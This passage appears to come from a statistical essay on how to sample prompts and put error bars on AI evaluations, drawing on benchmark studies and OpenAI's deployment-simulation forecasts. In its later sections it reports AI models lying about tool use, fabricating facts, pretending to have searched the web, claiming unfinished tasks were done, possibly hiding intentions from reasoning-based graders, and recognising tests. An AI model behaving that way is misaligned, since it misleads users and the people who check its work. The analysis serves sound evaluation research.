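The airline wants to know about next quarter's messages, which it can't list today. Statisticians have long worked with populations of this sort. Kline and Masten quote a 1908 footnote in which Student, the inventor of the t-test, wrote that his indefinitely large population "need not actually exist". But Student was assuming a superpopulation, and the airline may want the stronger guarantee of random selection.

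Random selection doesn't require a list of the things under study. Chauvet, Bouriaud and Brion (2023), in *An extension of the weight share method*, give the examples of homeless people, nomads and the trees in a forest. A surveyor can draw something else at random and then observe whatever is linked to it. For instance, the surveyor might draw a tenth of a city's meal services and interview everyone who eats there. Someone who uses two services has two chances of selection, so the weight share method gives person k the weight

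w_k = (sum of 1/πᵢ over the sampled services that person k uses) / (number of services that person k uses)

If a person uses two services and one is in the sample, their weight is 10/2, or 5. If both are in the sample, it is 10. The weight averages 1 over all possible samples, so the estimated total is unbiased. The surveyor has to ask each person how many services they use, but doesn't need a list of homeless people. Similarly, the airline could draw customers from its booking system and collect their conversations with the assistant, halving the weight where two customers share a conversation.

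Forest surveyors choose random points on a map and measure the trees around each one. A map contains infinitely many points, so each one has zero probability of being chosen. Chauvet and colleagues build on a 1993 result by Cordy, who showed that the Horvitz-Thompson estimator still works with an inclusion density in place of the inclusion probability. This density, the expected number of sampled points per unit of area, must be positive almost everywhere. With 100 random points in a forest of 1,000 hectares, it is 0.1 per hectare. If the surveyors measure every tree within a circle of 0.05 hectares around each point, a tree away from the forest's edge counts for 200 trees each time they measure it.

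Design-based inference can therefore be used even when the population is infinite. The set of text prompts is finite, but the result is useful for generators with continuous settings, such as the level of background noise in a voice message.

The airline can apply the same idea to time. Next quarter has 131,040 minutes, and the airline can draw 655 of them at random today, then save every message that customers send during those minutes. Every message sent that quarter then has an inclusion probability of about 1 in 200, even though it did not exist when the airline made the draw. Messages from the same minute enter the sample together, so a storm that fills a few minutes with similar complaints will make the estimate less precise but won't bias it.

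The result comes only after the quarter ends, when customers have already received the wrong promises. To decide whether to release the assistant, the airline has to use old messages to estimate the failure rate on new ones. It can bound the error in that estimate. If a share d of the total weight moves from some prompts to others, and the elicitation probabilities stay the same, the failure rate can't change by more than d. In the storm example, 10% of the weight moved from baggage questions to missed connections, and the failure rate rose by 7 percentage points.

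Customers rarely write exactly the same message twice. If the airline counts each distinct string separately, almost all of the weight moves to different strings every day, and the limit is useless. The limit becomes useful only if the airline groups messages by type and assumes that next quarter's messages about missed connections will cause failures about as often as last month's did. This assumption is a statistical model, even if the airline drew last month's messages at random. An operational profile of future use relies on the same kind of assumption, which is why Zhao wants profiles to be dated and to specify what changes would require a new assessment.

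### Prompts that the AI model helps to write

In a conversation, every prompt after the first contains the AI model's earlier replies, and the user's next message responds to them. The prompts' weights in the population therefore depend on the AI model under test, and replacing the model changes the population.

Suppose the airline's old assistant gave a vague first reply in 30% of conversations, after which the customer pressed for a clear answer. A new assistant is vague in only 10% of them. It makes a wrong promise 20% of the time when a customer presses it and 1% of the time otherwise. If the airline tests it on second messages from the old log, the failure rate will be 6.7%, but in use it will be 2.9%. Sampling the log at random would not fix this, because the old assistant's replies determined how often customers in the log pressed for an answer.

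A better approach is to treat the whole conversation as one unit. Let vₛ be the share of conversations that begin in situation s, and let qₛ be the probability that a conversation with this beginning contains a failure somewhere. The failure rate per conversation is then

F = the sum, over the possible beginnings, of vₛqₛ

The customer writes the first message before the assistant says anything, so the shares vₛ depend much less on which assistant the airline uses. The shares may still change slowly as customers learn what works. The later messages and replies become part of the chance process behind qₛ, much as random outputs were part of pᵢ.

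Reliability engineers already use this approach for software with memory. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues explain that an "input" may be the full sequence of interactions within a task, or everything since the last restart. In Zhao's main example, the unit is one conversation about a disputed bill. It ends when the customer gets an answer, is transferred to a person, gives up or reaches the turn limit, and the tester decides in advance how to score each ending. The company accepts the AI model only if a one-sided 95% upper limit on the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5%, so it would not accept a model with an estimate of 1.8% and an upper limit of 2.9%.

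A failure rate per conversation differs from a failure rate per reply. If each reply in a ten-reply conversation has an independent 1% chance of containing a failure, about 9.6% of conversations will contain at least one. The tester also has fewer observations for estimating the rate per conversation, since 1,000 ten-reply conversations provide 1,000 observations, not 10,000.

Zhao suggests that the unit for an agent may be a complete run, from a defined starting state to a defined end. The profile has to cover the tools available, the agent's permissions, the state of the files or websites it works on, and any human intervention. The grader also has to check intermediate actions, because an agent can delete the wrong folder and still give a correct final answer. Zhao considers a full framework for agents an open research task.

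Sampling supplies only the beginning of each conversation. After release, real customers write the rest. Before release, someone has to simulate those customers, just as OpenAI uses another language model to simulate tool responses when an agent departs from a recorded session. The random draw justifies generalizing from the sampled beginnings to all beginnings in the frame, but not from simulated customers to real ones.

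Memory that lasts between conversations makes the unit larger still. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that every task starts in a new session with nothing carried over, but say that long-context and agentic work violates this assumption. If an assistant remembers each customer, the airline can treat a customer's whole history as the unit. If the assistant learns from all customers together, there may be only one unit, which would leave the airline no way to draw a random sample.

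### Prompts that people choose because they cause failures

Some customers want the assistant to make a wrong promise. Suppose a particular wording always produces one, but only one message in a million uses it. A random sample of 1,000 messages would miss it 99.9% of the time, which would barely affect the estimated failure rate. Then someone posts the wording on a travel forum, and it grows to 2% of all messages. The failure rate rises from 5% to about 6.9%, and the weights have changed because the wording produces a failure that customers want.

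This is harder to deal with than a storm, because the customers are looking for the assistant's weaknesses. Drawing random minutes would still measure the attacks correctly while they were happening. But once the airline blocked the wording, customers would look for another, and the measured rate would no longer apply. Zhao accepts that adaptive attackers fall outside an operational profile, because they can choose inputs in response to defences, and assigns them to a separate security analysis based on worst cases or game theory.

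Stating the weights doesn't help much here either. F is a weighted average of the elicitation probabilities, so an attacker who knows them all can put all the weight on the prompt with the highest one. F then equals the largest pᵢ among the prompts the attacker can send, and a random sample can easily miss that prompt.

The airline can still ask a narrower question about attackers. It could draw 50 people at random from a register of 2,000 security testers, give each of them a day with the assistant, and record how many obtain a wrong promise. The sampling unit is now one person's attempt, including any changes they make to their approach during the day. The result would support a claim about what people on that register can do in a day against this version of the assistant. It would not cover more determined attackers, or the same people after they had shared what they learned.

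### A statistical model needs a population too

Model-based inference also needs a defined population, even though it doesn't need inclusion probabilities, because it has to predict outcomes for particular units or for a particular mixture of them. Royall could estimate total discharges because he knew how many beds the unobserved hospitals had. If nobody knows which prompts are unobserved or what features they have, researchers can't use a statistical model to predict the outcomes for those prompts.

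Assuming a superpopulation often hides the need to define a population of prompts. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that Miller's error bars and HiBayES, a Bayesian method for analysing AI tests that have groups within groups, both implicitly assume that the test data represent an operational profile, which neither defines. Their own method gives each group of tasks an explicit weight.

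Readers can't tell from the size of the standard error which population the analyst had in mind. As with prediction-powered inference, the design-based and superpopulation standard errors are nearly equal for a large log, so two analysts could report the same interval, one for last month's log and the other for an imaginary source of all future messages.

A statistical model does let us apply results from one population to another. Suppose the airline's 1,000 sampled messages included 800 about baggage, 150 refund requests and 50 about missed connections. To predict the failure rate in a storm, the airline can weight the estimated failure rate for each type by that type's share of messages during a storm. This again gives 12%, without any new tests. The standard error is about 1.0 percentage points, roughly what the airline would get from only 420 messages drawn during the storm and weighted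 by type. The 1,000 old messages give no more precision than that because only 50 of them are about missed connections, which matter most in a storm.

Design-based inference justifies part of this calculation. The airline can define its population as last month's log, reweighted to match a stormy day's mix of message types, and its random sample supports a claim about that population. A claim about an actual stormy day also requires the failure rate within each type to stay the same. If stranded passengers write longer and angrier messages, and the assistant fails on 90% of them instead of 70%, the true overall failure rate will be 15%.

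Reweighting can't supply a failure rate for a type that nobody sampled, such as the uploaded images in the earlier example. Zhao writes, "Weighting cannot replace observations from excluded regions". Reweighting also can't show whether the rate for a sampled type has changed. To find out, the airline could wait for the first storm, draw 100 of that day's messages about missed connections at random and grade the replies. That would be enough to distinguish a failure rate of 70% from one of 90%, because the standard error would be about 4.6 points or less at either rate.

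## What does the error bar on a benchmark score describe?

Most published figures for AI models are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions or tasks with an agreed way of grading the answers. A developer might report that an AI model answered 78% of 500 questions correctly, plus or minus 3.6 percentage points. But if the developer gave the AI model every question on the list, nobody drew a sample, so it isn't obvious what the 3.6 points describe.

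### How authors choose the questions

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks included any questions chosen at random from a defined set of possible tasks, and 7.0% used random selection alone. Benchmark developers more often picked questions to cover particular parts of a topic (55.2%) or filtered a larger collection by fixed rules (46.2%). For 12.3% of the benchmarks, they used only data that was easy to get, and for another 27.0% they did this for some of the questions. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

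Convenient questions can differ from others in ways that affect the score. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score doesn't predict how an AI model will handle larger numbers.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

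### An imaginary universe of questions

The standard justification for an error bar is Miller's hypothetical superpopulation of questions. The score then estimates the AI model's average over that whole universe, which Miller treats as the underlying skill. For scores sᵢ on n questions with average s̄, the standard error is

SE = √[ sum of (sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

The same formula would apply if the questions had been drawn at random from a huge question bank. Without a random draw, the tester has to assume that the questions nobody wrote resemble the ones in the benchmark.

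The formula also assumes independent draws, which is clearly wrong if several questions concern the same passage of text. Miller then treats the passages as the independent draws and uses a clustered standard error:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum covers every pair of different questions about the same passage, counting each pair in both orders. Like the design effect, it accounts for correlated results within a passage.

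Miller calculated the standard error both ways for Anthropic's AI models on three benchmarks. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Its questions therefore give about as much precision as 1,000 unrelated ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. It hardly changed on RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage. Miller concludes that the intervals Meta published for Llama 3 on reading-comprehension tests are probably too narrow.

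For a comparison between two AI models that answered the same questions, Miller recommends

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between their scores across questions. If each score has a standard error of 0.7 points and r is 0.5, the difference has a standard error of 0.7 points instead of 1.0.

Even so, small benchmarks can distinguish only large differences. In one of Miller's examples, a test needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. In another, with 198 questions and one answer per question, a difference must be about 13 points to be detected. With ten answers per question, this falls to about 7.5 points.

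### Small benchmarks and few sources

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, accept that benchmarks need error bars but object to the normal approximation Miller uses to calculate them. Difficult, specialised tests are often small because good questions are expensive. MLE Bench, for example, consists of 75 data-science competitions. In simulations with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests.

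If an AI model answers all 20 questions correctly, the usual interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older method for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. The lower end is about 84% for both the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a flat prior. These intervals are clearly better, but Bowyer and colleagues' simulations drew every question at random from the population the interval was meant to describe, so they don't test whether a real benchmark resembles such a draw.

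A benchmark can also have many questions but too few independent sources. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied this with GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school mathematics templates that each produce many versions of a problem. A small mathematics model answered 20 versions of each of 250 templates, and Qiu then repeatedly drew samples of 100 problems from this pool. The score for the whole pool was known, so Qiu could check how often the intervals contained it.

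Across draws, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.65 points with 100 different templates and 9.24 points with ten versions of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so it contained the pool's score 99% of the time with 100 templates but only 51% with ten. Resampling whole templates, which serves the same purpose as Miller's clustered standard error, raised coverage with ten templates from 51% to 85%.

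Qiu did the same with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, using published results for 129 AI systems. When all 40 tasks in a draw came from one repository, resampling repositories never produced an interval that contained the system's overall score, because a single repository gives no information about how much repositories differ. Qiu instead estimated the correlation within sources from earlier results and widened the ordinary interval by the corresponding design effect. This brought coverage close to 95% on both benchmarks, including for draws from one repository.

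The widened intervals describe the score on all 500 tasks. A claim about Python repositories in general would rest on only 12 repositories, even with the full benchmark, and those weren't chosen at random.

A published interval can also mislead because of when the tester stopped collecting results. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, simulated comparisons between two equally good systems. The tester recalculated the usual 95% interval for the difference after each batch and stopped as soon as the interval lay entirely above zero. This produced a false winner in 16.4% of simulations, compared with the 2.5% expected from a single planned check.

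### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

Miller's error bar describes generalised accuracy, which is performance across a universe of similar questions, but a reader may only want benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST known as AI 800-3, compares ways of estimating both. It uses simulated data and the results of 22 leading AI models on GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (academic questions in many languages).

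The simplest estimators in the report are "regression-free", meaning that they average the scores without a statistical model of the individual answers. Suppose an AI model answers each of n questions M times. The average score estimates both accuracies, but its variance depends on which one the tester means. With V_between and V_within again standing for the variance across questions and the average variance within a question, the variances are

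Benchmark accuracy: V_within / (nM)

Generalised accuracy: (V_between + V_within/M) / n

The table applies these formulas to a hypothetical benchmark of 200 questions whose chances of being answered correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Answers per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 2.2 points |
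| 100 | 0.3 points | 2.1 points |

More answers keep improving the estimate of benchmark accuracy, but after the first ten they hardly help with generalised accuracy.

Suppose one AI model beats another by 4 points on this benchmark, with ten answers per question from each. For benchmark accuracy, the gap is about 3.1 standard errors, so the tester can be confident that the winner is better on these 200 questions. For generalised accuracy, the gap is about 1.7 standard errors, even if the tester compares the models question by question and their chances of success have a correlation of 0.5, so another 200 questions of the same kind could easily put the loser ahead.

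Most published error bars use the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n. NIST explains that this is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes variation between questions even though the list of questions is fixed. In the example with one answer per question, it would give 3.5 points, while the correct figure for the fixed list is 2.9. The tester couldn't calculate the 2.9 from a single run. Without a statistical model, separating variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question requires at least two answers to some questions.

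On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar accuracy estimates. For generalised accuracy, the simple average had the widest intervals, the regression-free method with repeated answers had narrower ones, and the report's preferred method, a generalised linear mixed model, had the narrowest.

### Putting the universe into the statistical model

A generalised linear mixed model, or GLMM, treats each answer as the flip of a biased coin and writes the log-odds of success as a sum of effects. A simple version for a benchmark is

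log-odds that AI model a answers question i correctly = αₐ + uᵢ

where each uᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². The ability αₐ is a fixed effect, a separate number for each AI model. The easiness uᵢ is a random effect. This resembles the Rasch model that PromptEval used to fill in its tables, but the normal distribution also describes the questions that aren't on the list.

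Generalised accuracy is then the chance of success averaged over that distribution. For an AI model with α = 1 and τ = 2, the chance of success on a question of medium difficulty is 73%, but the average over the universe is about 65%. Hard questions lower the average more than easy ones raise it, because the chance of success cannot exceed 100%.

The analyst's choice of random effects determines how far the conclusions extend. In *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), several AI models answered the same yes-or-no questions about each of 200 research papers. For AI model i, question j and paper k, the GLMM was

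log-odds = α + βᵢ + γⱼ + rₖ, with rₖ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ_r²

Here the papers have random effects and the questions have fixed effects. If the assumptions hold, the comparison between AI models extends to other papers of the same kind but not to other questions.

Keller and colleagues found that a GLMM can give correct estimates of generalised accuracy with less uncertainty than regression-free methods. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. The simple version above, for instance, assumes that difficulties follow a normal distribution and that a hard question is equally hard for every AI model. NIST notes that GLMMs provide some means of checking their assumptions. For example, an analyst could look for questions that weak AI models answer correctly and strong ones get wrong. But an analyst can't tell from the answers whether the selection of questions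 was ignorable.

The GLMM also helps testers understand what is in a benchmark. In GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were the hardest for the 22 AI models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulties. A tester who defined "similar questions" by those labels might therefore get a universe of questions quite different in difficulty from the benchmark.

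A set of AI models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one involving tables of data and the other logical fallacies. The models answered any one table question more consistently than any one fallacy question, but their performance varied more across the table questions. To estimate generalised accuracy, a tester would therefore gain more from repeated answers on the fallacies task than on the table task, where new questions would be more useful.

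### How much do the weights matter?

All these methods usually count each question equally, which fits a universe with the same mix of questions as the benchmark. Ailem and colleagues examined four benchmarks with 8 to 14 AI models each and found that performance was correlated across questions, with groups of questions tending to produce similar patterns of success and failure across the models. When they reweighted the questions using these groups, some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking.

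They also tried 100,000 sets of random weights. Scores changed by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks and by up to 3% on the fourth, a test of summarising news stories. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, the top two models swapped places under about half of the weightings. On the news summaries, less than 0.01% of the weightings changed the order of a pair of models.

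The random weights are less informative than they seem. On ANLI's 1,200 test questions, they give the score of a model with accuracy near 50% a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, the same as the ordinary standard error. The most extreme of 100,000 weightings would then typically be about 6 points from the original score, even if the questions had nothing in common. The swaps on ANLI mostly show that the top two models were practically tied. Real users' weights would differ more systematically, by whole categories of questions.

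Hait applied more realistic weights to the MMLU results that Maia Polo and colleagues had collected for 15 AI models. The first set of weights counted each of the 57 subjects equally, the second weighted subjects by their number of questions, and the third doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The top score, for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, was 79.7% with the first set, 79.6% with the second and 77.6% with the third, but the ranking of the 15 models stayed the same.

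Hait deliberately chose three similar weightings, so this is weak evidence about larger changes in use. The result for the top two AI models is stronger. Llama-3-70B-Instruct beat Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct in every subject, by between 0.3 and 31.6 points. No set of subject weights can reverse their order, because a weighted average of positive differences is always positive. Changing the weights of questions within a subject could still reverse it.

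### When selection depends on the answers

Reweighting by subject doesn't help if the chosen questions are harder or easier than others on the same subject. This is a concern with benchmarks designed to be difficult. For ANLI, people wrote questions over several rounds, trying to fool an AI model. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, uses machine-generated wrong answers that were selected because they often fooled AI models. Models probably fail such questions more often than they would fail randomly drawn ones.

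The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity in 2018 that measures the damage. In the notation of *Big data, big problems* (2021), it is

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes in the population, and ρ is the correlation between an item's outcome and whether it is in the sample.

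To prove the identity, let Rᵢ be 1 if prompt i is in the sample and 0 if it isn't, and let yᵢ be its outcome. The average of Rᵢyᵢ over the population is f times the sample average, so the covariance of R and y is f × (sample average − population average). By the definition of correlation, this covariance also equals ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by f gives the identity, which holds however the tester chose the sample.

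Suppose a test contains 1,000 prompts from a population of 1,000,000, with ρ = 0.01 and σ = 0.5. The error is 0.01 × 31.6 × 0.5, or about 16 percentage points. A random sample of 1,000 would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, a tenth as large. The formula for effective sample size in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands* (2023) gives about ten, which means the 1,000 prompts give an estimate about as accurate as ten random ones would.

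A correlation of only 0.01 can reflect a strong selection bias when the sample is tiny compared with the population. A σ of 0.5 means that the AI model fails on half of all prompts. For the sample's failure rate to be 16 points too high, about 66% of its prompts must be failures, so a failing prompt was nearly twice as likely to enter the sample as a successful one. Someone looking for difficult questions could easily favor failing prompts that much.

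A larger test would only narrow the interval, as with the sample of long reports. If the authors collected 10,000 prompts with the same preference, the calculated standard error would fall from about 1.6 points to 0.5, but the estimate would still be 16 points too high.

The tester can't calculate ρ from the benchmark results, because it depends on the outcomes for prompts outside the sample. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) could calculate it for surveys about COVID-19 vaccination because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had separate figures for vaccinations. Benchmarks rarely have an outside figure like this. A random sample from the target population could provide an estimate, but the tester would first have to define that population. If the population is an infinite universe of "similar questions", f is zero and the identity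 can't be used.

The same identity applies to differences between AI models, with yᵢ as the difference in their results on prompt i. Suppose models A and B each fail on half of a population of one million prompts, and their failures are unrelated. A team builds a 1,000-question benchmark by trying prompts on A, and the prompts A fails are nearly twice as likely to be included as the ones it passes. A will then score about 34% and B about 50%. The gap is more than seven standard errors, although the two models have the same failure rate on the population.

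## What happens when the prompts are sampled from real use?

Drawing prompts at random from a usage log avoids the bias that comes from choosing difficult ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. In their method, deployment simulation, an unreleased model answers messages that users sent to its predecessor. The share of its replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of how often that behaviour will occur after release. OpenAI later measured the real rates, so it could compare them with the forecasts.

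### Replaying old conversations

The testers first draw user messages at random from the old AI model's log, with every eligible message equally likely to be selected. For each selected message, they delete everything after it and keep the conversation up to and including it, which they call the prefix. The new AI model then writes one reply to the prefix in an environment meant to match the real product. An automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking with separate instructions for each behaviour, classifies the reply as a failure or not.

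Let r(X→Y) be the failure rate when AI model X answers messages from Y's log, and let r(X) be X's real failure rate after release. Deployment simulation uses r(new→old) to forecast r(new). Every eligible message has the same weight in the failure rate F, so F is a rate per reply. Because the testers draw messages rather than conversations, a conversation with 20 user messages counts 20 times as much as one with a single message.

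The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven involve content that OpenAI prohibits or considers harmful, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are ways of misleading the user, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task.

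### What the random draw secures

Random selection justifies generalising from the sampled messages to all eligible messages in the same period. If 20 of 200,000 replies show a behaviour, the estimated rate is 10 per 100,000, and the exact 95% interval runs from about 6 to 15.

The eligible conversations leave out a lot of use, though. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its AI models. It excluded Temporary Chats, its employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the programming tool Codex and the API, through which other companies use its AI models. It also excluded conversations with file attachments, because its software couldn't process them. These exclusions are undercoverage for a claim about all use of GPT-5.4, and they probably remove much of the work in which an AI model acts through tools. Williams and colleagues accept that their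 figures best represent the traffic that remained.

The comparison with real rates can't reveal this error, because OpenAI measured the real rates with the same exclusions. If the excluded conversations make up 40% of all use, and a behaviour occurs in 30 of every 100,000 replies there but 10 of every 100,000 elsewhere, the overall rate is 18 per 100,000. A forecast of 10 would still match the measured rate exactly.

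Grading errors can go undetected in the same way. If the grader misses half of all failures both before and after release, a forecast of 10 will match a measured rate of 10 when the true rate is 20. A random sample of human labels could correct the figures, but Williams and colleagues relied on graders that OpenAI had already validated for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new AI models. Some of the graders rely on the AI model's written reasoning. For instance, a false statement counts as a "fabricated fact" only if the reasoning indicates that the AI model knew it was untrue. The grader would miss such cases if later AI models wrote less legible reasoning or learned to hide their intentions.

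The remaining steps in the argument are assumptions too, but a comparison with real rates can test them.

| Step | Support | Would the comparison after release reveal an error? |
|---|---|---|
| From sampled messages to all eligible messages in the old log | Random selection | Yes, and the standard error allows for it |
| From eligible use to excluded use | Assumption | No |
| From last period's users to next period's | Assumption | Yes |
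| From conversations with the old AI model to conversations with the new one | Assumption | Yes |
| From the replay environment, including tools, to the live product | Assumption | Yes |
| From the grader's verdicts to actual behaviour | Assumption and earlier validation | No |

The fourth step is needed because later messages in a conversation respond to the old AI model's replies, as they did in the airline's log. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that letting the simulation run for several turns, the apparent solution, didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

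### How good were the forecasts?

GPT-5.4 provided the strictest test. OpenAI registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. These final forecasts were made after the release, but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results, which came from 12 to 26 March.

OpenAI compared them with two simpler methods. The first uses "challenging prompts", which are real messages that had previously led to misbehaviour and that OpenAI uses for tests in its system cards. AI models fail far more often on these prompts than in ordinary use. For each behaviour, the testers therefore used three earlier models to fit a line relating the logarithms of the two failure rates, then used the line to forecast the new model's rate in ordinary use from its test result. The second method assumes that each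 behaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model.

Deployment simulation's most favourable result was in predicting whether rates of disallowed content would rise or fall. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a given kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts.

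This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The two methods differed in only five of the 13 cases, three about extremism and two about violent wrongdoing. No AI model failed any of the challenging prompts about extremism, so the challenging-prompt method predicted no change, which counted as wrong each time. Nine of the 13 cases also came from releases that OpenAI analysed in retrospect. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, deployment simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts were right 9 times.

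Forecasting the actual rates was harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous rate (GPT-5.2) | Forecast | Real rate (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
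| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools increased threefold, almost exactly as forecast. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the AI model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases, which is good for behaviours this rare. But in the rates published for GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours, the median error is about 1.5 both for deployment simulation and for carrying over the previous rate. The largest error from carrying over the rate was a factor of about 5, for extremism.

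For the registered comparison, Williams and colleagues gave each forecast p a score based on the real rate θ:

score = −[θ ln p + (1 − θ) ln(1 − p)]

Lower scores are better, and forecasting a real rate exactly gives the lowest possible score for that rate. Deployment simulation scored better than the previous rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. To test the difference, the researchers recalculated the average for every way of swapping the two methods' scores on some of the behaviours. In 66% of these, the result was at least as favourable to deployment simulation as the real one (p = 0.66). The study therefore found no overall gain over assuming that the rates would not change.

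A few behaviours largely determined this result. Deployment simulation's large advantage on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its large disadvantage on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference. With only 20 behaviours, the test could easily miss a real advantage. The result also depended on corrections the team made after seeing the outcomes. Before them, the p-value was 0.20. The corrections included fixing a copying error that had registered the previous rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

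The method did better when rates changed substantially. For 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer to the new rate than the previous rate was. Developers most need to know about these changes, but nobody can tell before release which behaviours will change this much. OpenAI acknowledges that if the method sometimes makes large errors, a forecast of a large increase may be one of them.

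Deployment simulation also gave better estimates than the challenging prompts for 6 of the 9 behaviours that both methods covered (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this result shouldn't count as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the challenging-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

Replaying conversations can also reveal failures that nobody had thought to track. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated audit of simulated replies would have found it before release. Williams and colleagues consider this evidence encouraging but limited, because it concerns one fairly common behaviour and they ran the audit retrospectively.

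### Why the largest errors occurred

Chance can't explain why the forecast for calculator hacking was so far below the real rate. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, or about three cases in roughly 200,000 replies. The exact 95% interval for three cases extends only to about 4.4 per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release. This time GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own log instead of GPT-5.2's. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate then splits into two parts:

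r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

In the first part, the same AI model answers in the same replay environment, and only the source of the messages differs. This part measures the error from using old prompts, including any effect of the old AI model's earlier replies. In the second part, the AI model and the source of the messages are the same, but one rate comes from the replay and the other from the live product. This part measures the error from differences between the replay environment and the live product. The two errors can partly cancel if one raises the forecast and the other lowers it.

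Differences between the replay environment and the live product caused more of the largest errors than the changed prompts did. If the replay had matched the live product perfectly, the largest remaining error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore have lowered the rate of calculator hacking at least eightfold. Williams and colleagues suspect this was mainly because they generated replies with different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. Calculator hacking also involves a browser, so its rate may be especially sensitive to how tools work in the replay.

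Survey statisticians usually worry more about whom they ask than about whether being interviewed changes people's answers. Here the change in answers was the bigger problem, and a larger sample wouldn't have reduced it.

A developer can look for this problem before release by having the current AI model replay its own conversations and comparing the result with its known failure rate. The check isn't conclusive, because the new model may use tools that the current one rarely uses.

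The old prompts caused smaller errors, probably in part because the AI models in the GPT-5 series are similar. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would still work if a model's abilities suddenly expanded. Even for a single model, the rates varied considerably from week to week. The typical variation during one model's time in use was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although updates to the developer's instructions may be partly responsible. Their analysis suggests that it is better to draw messages from the most recent weeks than from a long period.

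### Can the AI model tell that it is being tested?

AI models often recognise ordinary tests as artificial, and replaying real conversations could also solve this problem. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of conversations and asked it to classify each as real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the records from ordinary evaluations. It seemed to rely on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions. Many of its mistakes on real conversations involved people informally testing ChatGPT or asking for help with schoolwork.

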